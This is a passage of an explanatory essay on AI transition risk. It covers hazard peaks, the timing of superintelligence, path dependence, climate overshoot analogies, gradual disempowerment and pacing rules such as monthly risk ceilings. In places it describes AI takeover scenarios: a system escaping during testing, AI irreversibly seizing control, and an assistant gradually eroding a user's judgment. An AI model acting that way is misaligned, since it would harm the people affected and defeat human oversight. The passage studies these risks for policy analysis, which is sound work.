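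These results depend on a planner who responds sensibly to the danger, and the authors accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) names poor coordination as one thing that could prevent the Kuznets curve. In one of its scenarios, the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Steady exponential growth then adds the same amount to the hazard every year, so the hazard never peaks and extinction is eventually certain.

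### Doubts about the fall after the peak

Thorstad disputes the argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because the future could be so long. The argument works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He considers cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period. If that period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 percent a century, the cut is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life. If the period lasts twenty centuries and the risk then drops to the same level, the cut is worth only three centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the risk drops only to 1 percent a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

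Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall so far and so fast. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details in their work about how this would happen or how much it would help. If the world's countries united and began to care about everyone, the largest countries would consider the safety of at most twenty times as many people as they do now, because they already contain more than 5 percent of the world's population. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a far larger change. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000.

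Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he has several objections to the version in Aschenbrenner's earlier draft. In that version, danger comes from consumption, although advances in machine learning or biology could be dangerous even if nobody consumed more. It also assumes that society can become safer by moving workers and researchers into safety work. But such research could itself create danger. For example, a tool that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Finally, safety is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so countries are likely to do too little.

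The 2024 model addresses the first of these objections, because technology itself now raises the hazard at any given x. It addresses the last objection less well, because its planner acts for everyone.

Thorstad's standard is also stricter than a forecast of the AI transition requires. A fall in risk from 20 percent a century to 2 percent would not support the argument he is attacking, but it would still mean the hazard had a clear peak. The alternatives to such a peak also need defending. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so the hazard was presumably low for most of that time. Anyone who thinks it is high now already believes that it rose sharply once, and guessing that it will stay high forever is not obviously safer than guessing that it will fall again. This is a reason not to dismiss the hypothesis of a peak, but it doesn't support any particular date or height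 for one.

Many people who work on AI risk expect it to fall for a different reason. They think an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what people want, would end the danger. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many separate questions about AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, examines it in more detail and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman: "Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)." Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50 percent likely to reach such a secure state.

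Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument may need. For example, the AI must be able to deal with dangers such as engineered pandemics and keep them under control indefinitely. It could instead speed up biotechnology faster than anyone can manage the new risks, or make the world richer without making it safer. Rethink Priorities assigns no probabilities to the individual premises but thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument low credence. If 18 independent premises each had a 90 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 15 percent chance that all of them were.

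That calculation understates how likely the hazard is to fall. The premises are not independent, and Rethink Priorities accepts that some may be unnecessary. Several concern whether the long future would be good or which moral theory is correct, which have no bearing on whether the hazard falls. A more serious problem is that no one has seen an aligned superintelligence reduce other risks, so the size of the fall is a guess. If the argument is right, though, the world cannot reach safety by waiting to become wiser or richer. It has to take the dangerous step of building superintelligence at some point, and can only choose when.

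### When to take the dangerous step

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

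Most of the paper is about whether to wait for a safer launch. In the simplest case, if people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 percent of them die in each year of delay. If the launch has an 80 percent chance of success, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by at least 2.5 percent of 80, or 2 percentage points. The best wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is longest at rates of progress between these extremes. If the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

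Bostrom expects the speed of safety progress to change once researchers can study the actual system. He divides the time before launch into phases. He calls the system AGI (artificial general intelligence) and does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

| Phase | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI is ready to deploy | 0 to 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate |
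| 2a: researchers first have the real system | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| 2b: they continue with help from advanced AI | About a year | Fast |
| 2c: the easier problems have run out | Several years | Moderate |
| 2d: only fundamental research remains | Indefinite | Very slow |

In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Shortening Phase 1 by a year loses only a moderate amount of safety progress, while the first months of Phase 2 produce a lot of it.

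Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. At the start of Phase 2, the decision-maker knows only that the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best launch date now depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. The decision-maker should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most cases, the expected delay is still greater than zero.

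Counting only people now alive greatly affects these results. In the model, 2.5 percent of them die during each year of delay. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the harm from a year of delay is instead the chance of an unrelated existential catastrophe during that year. If that chance is 0.1 percent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a year's delay is worthwhile for a safety improvement 25 times smaller than if only people now alive counted. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be justified in principle if they reduced existential risk.

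The 97 percent figure also depends heavily on how much very long lives are valued. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. The simple model treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, but Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He makes a mild adjustment for this, taken from health economics, which by itself would lower the limit only to about 93 percent. People who think life beyond seventy or so adds little should want a much later launch. Bostrom argues against that view, saying that old age would no longer mean ill health.

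The recommended pause depends on an assumed burst of safety progress in Phases 2a and 2b. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The main models also place the risk from AGI at launch, so they treat a year of studying the system beforehand as safe. Bostrom recognizes that the period just before launch could be unusually deadly, because near-AGI systems might spread bioweapons or help start a major war. When he doubles the death rate in Phase 2, the best pause becomes slightly shorter. That accounts for some of the danger of waiting, but a system could also escape during testing, which would be a catastrophe before launch, and a longer pause would give it more time to escape.

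Finally, nobody controls the timing. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, progress afterwards could be explosive. Pausing too early might also make people less willing to accept a later pause that would do more good. His own advice is also vulnerable to the intense competition he expects to drive Phase 1, since a developer whose rivals are three months behind could not pause for a year without losing its lead.

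## When temporary damage becomes permanent

Even an enormous disaster can look small over enough time, provided that humanity recovers. In 2002, Bostrom called the worst disasters people had lived through, including the Second World War, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." He accepted that they were tragic for the people caught up in them, but argued that they had barely changed the total amount of human happiness and suffering and had not decided the long-term fate of the species.

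Suppose humanity could last another million years and every century has the same value. A disaster that makes one century worthless, followed by a full recovery, destroys a ten-thousandth of the total value. The expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is ten times as large. Someone who cares only about the total should therefore accept the ruined century if it removes that chance of extinction. By the same reasoning, a forecaster could ignore the worst point of an AI transition if the world will fully recover from it.

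An essay on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) distinguishes minimizing expected deaths from maximizing humanity's long-term potential, two aims that usually go together. Preventing a pandemic that would kill a billion people clearly serves the first aim, but it serves the second only if the pandemic would have changed humanity's long-term course. The essay focuses on the second aim, which includes avoiding both existential catastrophes and other lasting changes for the worse. This leaves open how often a temporary disaster has lasting effects.

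### What recovery can leave behind

If the ruined century also raises the chance of later extinction by one percentage point, that increase alone is a hundred times as bad as the century itself. So even people who care only about the endpoint need to know how the worst point affects later risks. After a two-year war over AI, trade and incomes might return to normal within a decade, while the governments that fought it might refuse for much longer to cooperate on controlling the next dangerous system. An income index would show a full recovery, but the hazard rate would still be higher than if the war had never happened. In a worse case, another shock might cut the recovery short.

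Bostrom's argument also assumes that humanity has a very long future ahead, so it is open to Thorstad's objection that the risk of extinction may not fall far enough to make that likely. If the risk stayed at 20 percent a century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. Ruining one of them would then be a quarter as bad as extinction, which is too large a loss to treat as minor.

A different reply rejects adding up gains and losses across people. A parent who loses a child in a famine in 2030 gets nothing from the prosperity of 2100, and many people think that gains to strangers in the far future can't cancel such a loss. Better forecasts won't settle this ethical disagreement, but they can at least show how many people would be harmed and for how long.

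### How early accidents settle the outcome

A crisis can also have permanent effects by determining which technologies or institutions survive. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on the order and timing of earlier events.

An urn with one red and one blue ball shows how this can work. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. The colours could stand for two rival technologies, with each new user copying a randomly chosen existing user. The first three draws have a 1 in 4 chance of all being red (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), in which case the urn then holds four red balls and one blue. From there, the red share eventually settles at a level that varies from run to run, but it averages 80 percent and is above half in 15 cases out of 16. If the urn had held 500 balls of each colour, the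 same three red draws would have moved the red share from 50 percent to only 50.15 percent.

In this urn, each colour gains new balls in proportion to its share. In his foreword to a book by W. Brian Arthur, the economist Kenneth Arrow points to Arthur's work on nonlinear urns, where the gains need not be proportional. If the leading colour gains more than its share of new balls, it can end up with almost all the balls in the urn.

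Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, builds an economic model with this property. Two kinds of people arrive at a market in random order. One kind naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology also improves as more people adopt it. Once A is far enough ahead, even people who would naturally prefer B choose A. Suppose a lead of three users is enough:

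| Order of arrival | Users of A | Users of B | What later arrivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B | 6 | 0 | Everyone chooses A |
| B, B, B, A, A, A | 0 | 6 | Everyone chooses B |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | The contest is still open |

The same six people produce three different results. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, notes that lock-in is certain eventually if both kinds of people are equally common. If lock-in requires a lead of three, it takes nine arrivals on average. The lead follows a random path like those in the section on first passage, but it can't come back once it crosses the threshold. Arthur shows that the winner need not be the better technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

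Something similar could happen during an AI transition. After a severe cyberattack, a government might give one company emergency control over who can use powerful AI systems. Hospitals, banks and the army would then build their own systems around the company's, and each addition would make the arrangement harder to replace. The damage from the attack might be gone in a year, but the company's control could last for decades. A good rule could become entrenched in the same way, for example if an early scare led to international inspections that every country came to rely on.

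The model shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. Lock-in requires increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Where an option becomes less attractive instead, for example because it gets crowded, early leads tend to shrink. Nobody has established which AI institutions have increasing returns. Even where they do, a forecaster might be able to predict that one arrangement will win but not which one.

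### Climate targets and the peak

Climate scientists have already had to decide whether to aim for a good endpoint or a low peak. In an overshoot, global warming exceeds a target, such as 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and later falls back to it.

*A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the common practice of designing scenarios to reach a given temperature in 2100. The computer models behind these scenarios calculate the cheapest way to meet the target. They give less weight to later costs and assume that people will be able to remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050. The cheapest plan is therefore to cut emissions slowly, exceed the target temperature in the middle of the century and remove the excess carbon dioxide afterwards.

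Rogelj and his co-authors propose specifying the temperature path directly, by when warming peaks, how high it peaks, and whether the temperature then holds steady or falls. In their simulations, they set the date of the peak by choosing the year when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero (2050, 2060 or 2070), and its level by capping total emissions up to that year. They set the later trend by choosing how much carbon dioxide people remove each year afterwards, from none to about 11 billion tonnes. Because the peak is set separately from later removal, a plan to remove more carbon in 2090 can no longer justify a higher peak in 2060.

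The choice of target therefore affects what people plan as well as how they describe the result. People who planned only for a good world in 2040 could make the same mistake with AI, accepting several very dangerous years because they expect advanced AI to repair the damage later.

*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if temperatures come back down. It estimates that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea levels in 2300, on top of about 80 cm without any overshoot. Lost species do not return, and heat waves during the overshoot kill people who would otherwise have lived. Interrupted schooling and slower economic growth can affect families and whole countries long afterwards, especially poor ones. Cooling is still worthwhile, because a slow decline in temperature prevents about 40 cm of sea-level rise compared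 with staying at the peak.

The return to lower temperatures is also less certain than typical scenarios suggest. Schleussner and co-authors ran 2,237 versions of a simple climate model on a single emissions path. They chose a path on which, in the median case, warming peaks near 1.5°C and no later carbon dioxide removal is needed. In the middle half of the runs, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 required between zero and 400 billion tonnes of removal. Methods other than planting forests currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year. A forecaster who assumes that aligned AI will undo the harms of the transition is likewise relying on a repair technology that does not yet exist at the necessary scale.

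Even a reliable recovery may come too late to affect how people should prepare. Schleussner's team estimates that planners would need to look at least 50 years ahead before the prospect of cooling changed their decisions today, but the European Union's adaptation strategy covers three decades. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall therefore has to plan for conditions close to the peak. A government deciding how many people its unemployment insurance must support would have to do the same.

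### How far and how long

Many parts of the climate have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change feeds on itself. For example, a melting ice sheet exposes darker ground, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. But crossing the threshold does not always tip the system, because the system takes time to respond.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how much time there is. If a slowly changing pressure on the system rises above the threshold and comes back, the system avoids tipping as long as

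d · R · t² ≤ 16 (approximately),

where R is the greatest distance above the threshold, t is the time spent above it, and d measures how quickly the system reacts. Staying above the threshold for twice as long means that the greatest safe distance is only a quarter as large.

The formula was tested on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the land and air reflect too much sunlight. The share reflected is now 0.47, and the threshold is about 0.53. The formula predicts that the monsoon in this model will recover if R · t² is below about 4.4, where R is the largest amount by which the share exceeds the threshold and t is the time it spends above it. The monsoon recovered when R was 0.02 and t was 11 units of time (R · t² = 2.4), but shut down when R was 0.03 and t was 13.3 units (R · t² = 5.3).

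Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the idea to simple models of several parts of the climate. In each of these scenarios, warming eventually settles at 1.5°C:

| Peak warming | Years until it settles at 1.5°C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 3,500 | The Atlantic Ocean circulation collapses |
| 6°C | 1,150 | The Atlantic Ocean circulation weakens, then recovers |
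| 3.5°C | 350 | The ice cap melts, but the Amazon forest survives |
| 5°C | 120 | The ice cap survives, but the Amazon forest dies back |

All four paths have the same final temperature, so a forecast of that temperature could not distinguish between them. A forecast of the peak alone would not be enough to predict the damage either. The Atlantic circulation, which has a threshold of 4°C in this model, survives the path with the higher peak and collapses on the one with the lower peak. The best path can also differ between systems, because the slow-reacting ice cap can withstand a high, brief peak, whereas the fast-reacting forest survives only if the peak is low.

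These models are deliberately simple, and their thresholds are assumptions. Random disturbances can also tip a system before it reaches the threshold, so in practice the risk changes gradually around the limit the formula gives. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, a recent review by Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), adds that other pressures, such as deforestation in the Amazon, can lower the thresholds. It puts the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs at about 1.2°C, with a response time of ten years, and for the Greenland ice sheet at 1.5°C, with a response time of 10,000 years. Norman Steinert, who co-wrote the review, told CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, that limiting the duration of an overshoot is arguably even more important than limiting its peak. He added that a higher peak usually takes longer to reverse.

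Nobody has measured the thresholds or response times of institutions under pressure from AI, so we can't put numbers for an AI transition into this formula. The comparison still suggests asking how quickly each thing we want to protect would fail. A bank can collapse in days, so a short panic may destroy it. A country's supply of trained doctors would probably survive a year in which AI did most of their work, but might not survive twenty years in which hardly anyone went to medical school. A forecast that reported only the depth of the worst point would miss the danger of such a long decline.

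### A decline with no trough

In the examples so far, something gets worse and then at least partly recovers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path on which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government and never regain it. This path doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or AI systems plotting to take power.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people now. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reason to keep people reasonably well off. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and managers lose out to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to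 its citizens. The companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their position by voting.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use. Relative disempowerment could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls steadily from 90 to 18 percent. The resources they control double, possibly without falling in any year. An index of income would then show no drawdown, even though people's share had fallen by four-fifths and was at its lowest on the last day.

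If human influence only declines, the worst point is the end. A forecaster who looks only for a crash or a peak in the hazard rate would miss this danger. There may still be a critical moment when people lose the ability to reverse the decline, and as with an ice sheet, it could come long before the worst damage.

This argument also weakens the historical case for expecting recovery. Kulveit's team points out that even the cruellest past regimes depended on human labour, which left people some influence and helped bring down systems that failed to meet their basic needs. Bostrom's "ripples" all happened while regimes still depended on people in this way. If AI systems could run an economy and an army without people, a bad government might last much longer than any before it.

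A gradual decline may end in a sudden collapse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in a single overwhelming event, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which repeated disruptions weaken society until one event triggers a collapse. Forecasters could then try to predict the collapse, but society would have to take most of the useful precautions years earlier, while each disruption still looked manageable.

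The same difficulty can arise with individual users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the assistant could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. The paper calls the tendency to overlook such harms "trajectory neglect." It proposes a problem to study and does not claim that the harm is common. It also mentions research in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions.

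The evidence for gradual disempowerment is also mostly argument. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and his colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI could take over nearly all thinking work. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical trend, but it does not show how fast human influence would decline or whether people would stop the decline. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident could interrupt that progress, and might alarm people into defending their influence while they still could. A visible crisis might therefore leave the world better off in the end than a smooth and prosperous decline in human influence would.

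## Scenarios of an AI takeoff, and limits on monthly risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation spreads the danger over centuries, with a peak hazard of about 0.18 percent a year. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates the danger in a much shorter period. In its worked example, there is a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humanity within a year and a half. That is an average hazard of almost 8 percent a month, about 500 times the peak monthly hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

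The year and a half is the takeoff period. It begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The post followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development. It describes four things the United States could do on its own:

- Pause temporarily, for example by making companies use all their computing power ("compute") to serve customers.
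- Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish.
- Let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and cap it at, say, 1 percent a month.

The group thinks the cap on risk would be the best rule if the government could run it well, because the other rules limit speed, which is only a rough proxy for danger. But the group expects the cap to be the hardest rule to run.

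### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The group guesses that regulation based on such assessments could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095, or just under 1 percent, which matches the group's figure. The same calculation for the 75 percent risk at full speed gives 2.6 percent.

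The reconstruction works only if the takeoff still lasts 18 months, but the regulation is partly meant to slow it down. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, the average monthly risk would have to be about 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. The table shows the cumulative risk at a constant 1 percent per month.

| How long it lasts | One company at 1 percent a month | Three companies at 1 percent each |
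|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 16% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 59% |
| 10 years | 70% | 97% |

A risk of one percent a month sounds much safer than it is. The post calls the figure "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour.

The group would set the monthly maximum above 1 percent because it expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones. If the risk in early months is well below the average, the risk in later months has to be above it for the total to reach 40 percent. A maximum of 1 percent would be stricter than the policy in the example, and perhaps no company could follow it while staying ahead of China. How far above 1 percent the maximum should be depends on how steeply the hazard rises.

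### A hazard that peaks in the last three months

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model around the group's numbers. A lab divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Three equations describe what happens:

Ḟ = φ(F) · √(xK)

Ṡ = σ · y(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

In the first equation, F is capability, which goes from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for capability research. The square root means quadrupling the compute used for capability research only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because more capable models are better at AI research.

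S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, and Ṡ is the speed at which it grows. Gan scales S so that each additional 0.69 halves the hazard. The share of compute used for safety research is s. At full speed, s is 5 percent and y(s) is 1. Putting all compute into safety would raise y(s) only to 2.74, because extra compute has diminishing returns. The productivity of safety research is σ. Nobody knows its value, so Gan chooses the one at which a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. With this "fitted" productivity, a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

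The last equation gives the hazard rate λ. It adds state risk, h(F), to step risk, k(F)·Ḟ, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same factor.

At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. If it stayed at 1.20 for one month, the chance of takeover in that month would be 70 percent. Progress is slow at first, and capability reaches the halfway mark only after 15.1 months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes after that mark, and therefore within the last three months. Those months are a sixth of the period, so their average hazard is about 4.5 times the average for the whole period.

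| Part of the takeoff period | Cumulative hazard | Chance of takeover, if none has happened before |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 months | 0.35 | 29% |
| Last 3 months | 1.04 | 65% |
| All 18 months | 1.39 | 75% |

This curve shows how far a maximum can exceed an average. If the regulated path had the same shape, an average risk of 1 percent a month per company would mean about 4.5 percent in the last three months and nearly 16 percent at the very end. A limit of 16 percent would then not restrain any company, even in the most dangerous month.

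The late peak results from the model's assumptions and is not a finding about AI. The hazard rises about 255-fold because Gan assumes that progress is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, and that each bit of progress is nine times as dangerous by then. Even if every bit of progress were equally dangerous, the acceleration would put half of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. Someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate so much therefore has little reason to expect the danger to be so concentrated.

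### When a ceiling conflicts with a deadline

A risk ceiling says how dangerous any month may be. A regulator who worries about foreign rivals may also want a deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so Gan requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late. (The rival is present only through this deadline. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), deals with races between labs.)

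Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Advancing slowly reduces step risk but not state risk, so the lab has to halve the state risk almost six times through safety research. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows.

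If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take 34 months, and no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least 57 percent of the fitted productivity. The regulator must promise both before it knows how productive safety research will be.

Gan proposes keeping both promises through "learn-then-replay." For a year, the lab stops improving its AI and puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops AI along the full-speed path, one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so matching the original pace takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. The remaining 87.5 percent goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

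Both promises hold under this plan as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan leaves open whether any plan would work. At 69 percent, the chance of takeover is 8 percent. Gan compares that with 75 percent at full speed, but the 75 percent figure assumes the fitted productivity. With the weaker safety research, the model's equations give a full-speed risk of nearly 90 percent. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2 percent.

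Under the plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The five-year loss is small for two and a half years without service because, in the model, services grow so fast that the first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year value. Companies seem unlikely to accept the plan, since they would have no revenue from customers while paying for eight times as much compute by month 18. In a milder version, with 7.5 months of learning, customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years and about half over the first two. This version leaves a risk of 8 percent, but works only if safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value.

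### A much lower peak with nearly the same total

The ceiling alone does far less to reduce the chance of takeover. Gan simulates a lab that goes at full speed until its hazard reaches the ceiling in month 13, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the compute it saves into safety research. The peak hazard falls by a factor of 24, from 1.20 to 0.049 a month, but the chance of takeover falls only from 75 to 64.5 percent because the lab spends almost 17 months at the ceiling.

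Minimum shares of compute do better in this scenario. If the lab uses 25 percent of its compute for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research from the beginning, it also finishes a year late, but the chance of takeover is about 16 percent, roughly a quarter of the chance under the ceiling. The total risk is lower even though, by the model's equations, the hazard reaches roughly 0.08 a month at the end, which would violate the ceiling.

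The simulated lab does badly under the ceiling because it waits until month 13 to expand its safety research, so its result is not a general argument against ceilings. Learn-then-replay obeys the same ceiling with a risk of 2 percent, which shows that the total risk under the ceiling depends almost entirely on how the lab prepares. If safety research is weak, the ceiling can increase the risk. At half the fitted productivity, with the hazards rescaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the lab finishes 25 months late and the risk rises to about 82 percent. Without the rescaling, full speed carries a 94 percent risk, and the ceiling reduces it to 88 percent.

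Sources also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. It criticizes fixed compute shares because most of the time they add comes early. In Gan's basic scenario, though, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the very start, when it can cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting the pause after about month 17 raises the risk, because the lab's model is already dangerous during the pause and little later danger remains for the research to reduce.

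The best time to pause depends mainly on how safety research changes as AI improves. Gan's basic scenario assumes that early and late research are equally productive and that early knowledge fully protects later models. If productivity instead triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best date for the pause moves to month 9. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately, so pausing early is still not a serious mistake. Bostrom's recommendation to pause after building the system relies on a larger burst of progress at that point.

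### Ceilings, budgets and speed limits

A ceiling on monthly risk does not limit how long the danger lasts, so a risk of 1 percent a month can add up to 70 percent over ten years. Even with the one-year deadline, Gan's ceiling guarantees only that the total risk will not exceed 77 percent.

A budget for total risk would limit the cumulative hazard directly. For example, a budget that kept the chance of takeover below 10 percent would allow the companies a combined cumulative hazard of 0.105. They could spread this evenly over 30 months, at 0.0035 a month, or use nearly all of it in the final week. A monthly ceiling that guaranteed the same total over 30 months would have to be 0.0035, one fourteenth of Gan's. That is below the hazard in the first month at full speed, so the ceiling would restrict the lab while the danger is still small. A budget would let the lab take less risk early and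 more in the steps that require it.

Total risk can exceed its budget even after a government tells the lab to stop advancing, because state risk continues for as long as the latest model is in operation. The regulator therefore has to predict future hazards well enough to stop the lab while some of the budget is left. A monthly ceiling requires only an estimate for the coming month, so assessors can apply it without knowing how long the danger will last. That is its main attraction, although total risk is what matters for an irreversible catastrophe.

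A speed limit restricts how fast the technology advances, but the peak and total risk still depend on how dangerous each advance turns out to be. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows why such a rule might work well when the company knows more than the regulator. In the paper's model, a company irreversibly scales up a technology that may be good or bad. People learn about the technology by using it more, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company is too willing to take risks, either because other people suffer part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

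The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows. It makes this path the maximum, adjusting it as new information arrives, and lets the company go slower. The company will do so only if it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Because the company likes risk more than society does, whenever it chooses to slow down, society would want it to as well. On average, society does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision, whatever the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule can guarantee more, and that, of the rules that guarantee as much, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

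The "worst case" in this worst-case guarantee is the least favourable combination of what the company knows and wants, not the worst moment on the path. The guarantee covers the total expected benefit over time, so the best speed limit could allow a brief, very high peak in risk if the expected gains were large enough. The model also includes only one company and leaves open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

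Gan's results also show that speed limits that do not adapt can increase risk. The fixed compute shares that cut the risk to 16 percent would raise it by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a newer proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of this kind, set at 15 percent from January 2027, would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

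Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people choose to build AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he proposes a legal speed limit on AI that builds the next AI, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally.

### Nobody can read the hazard off a dial

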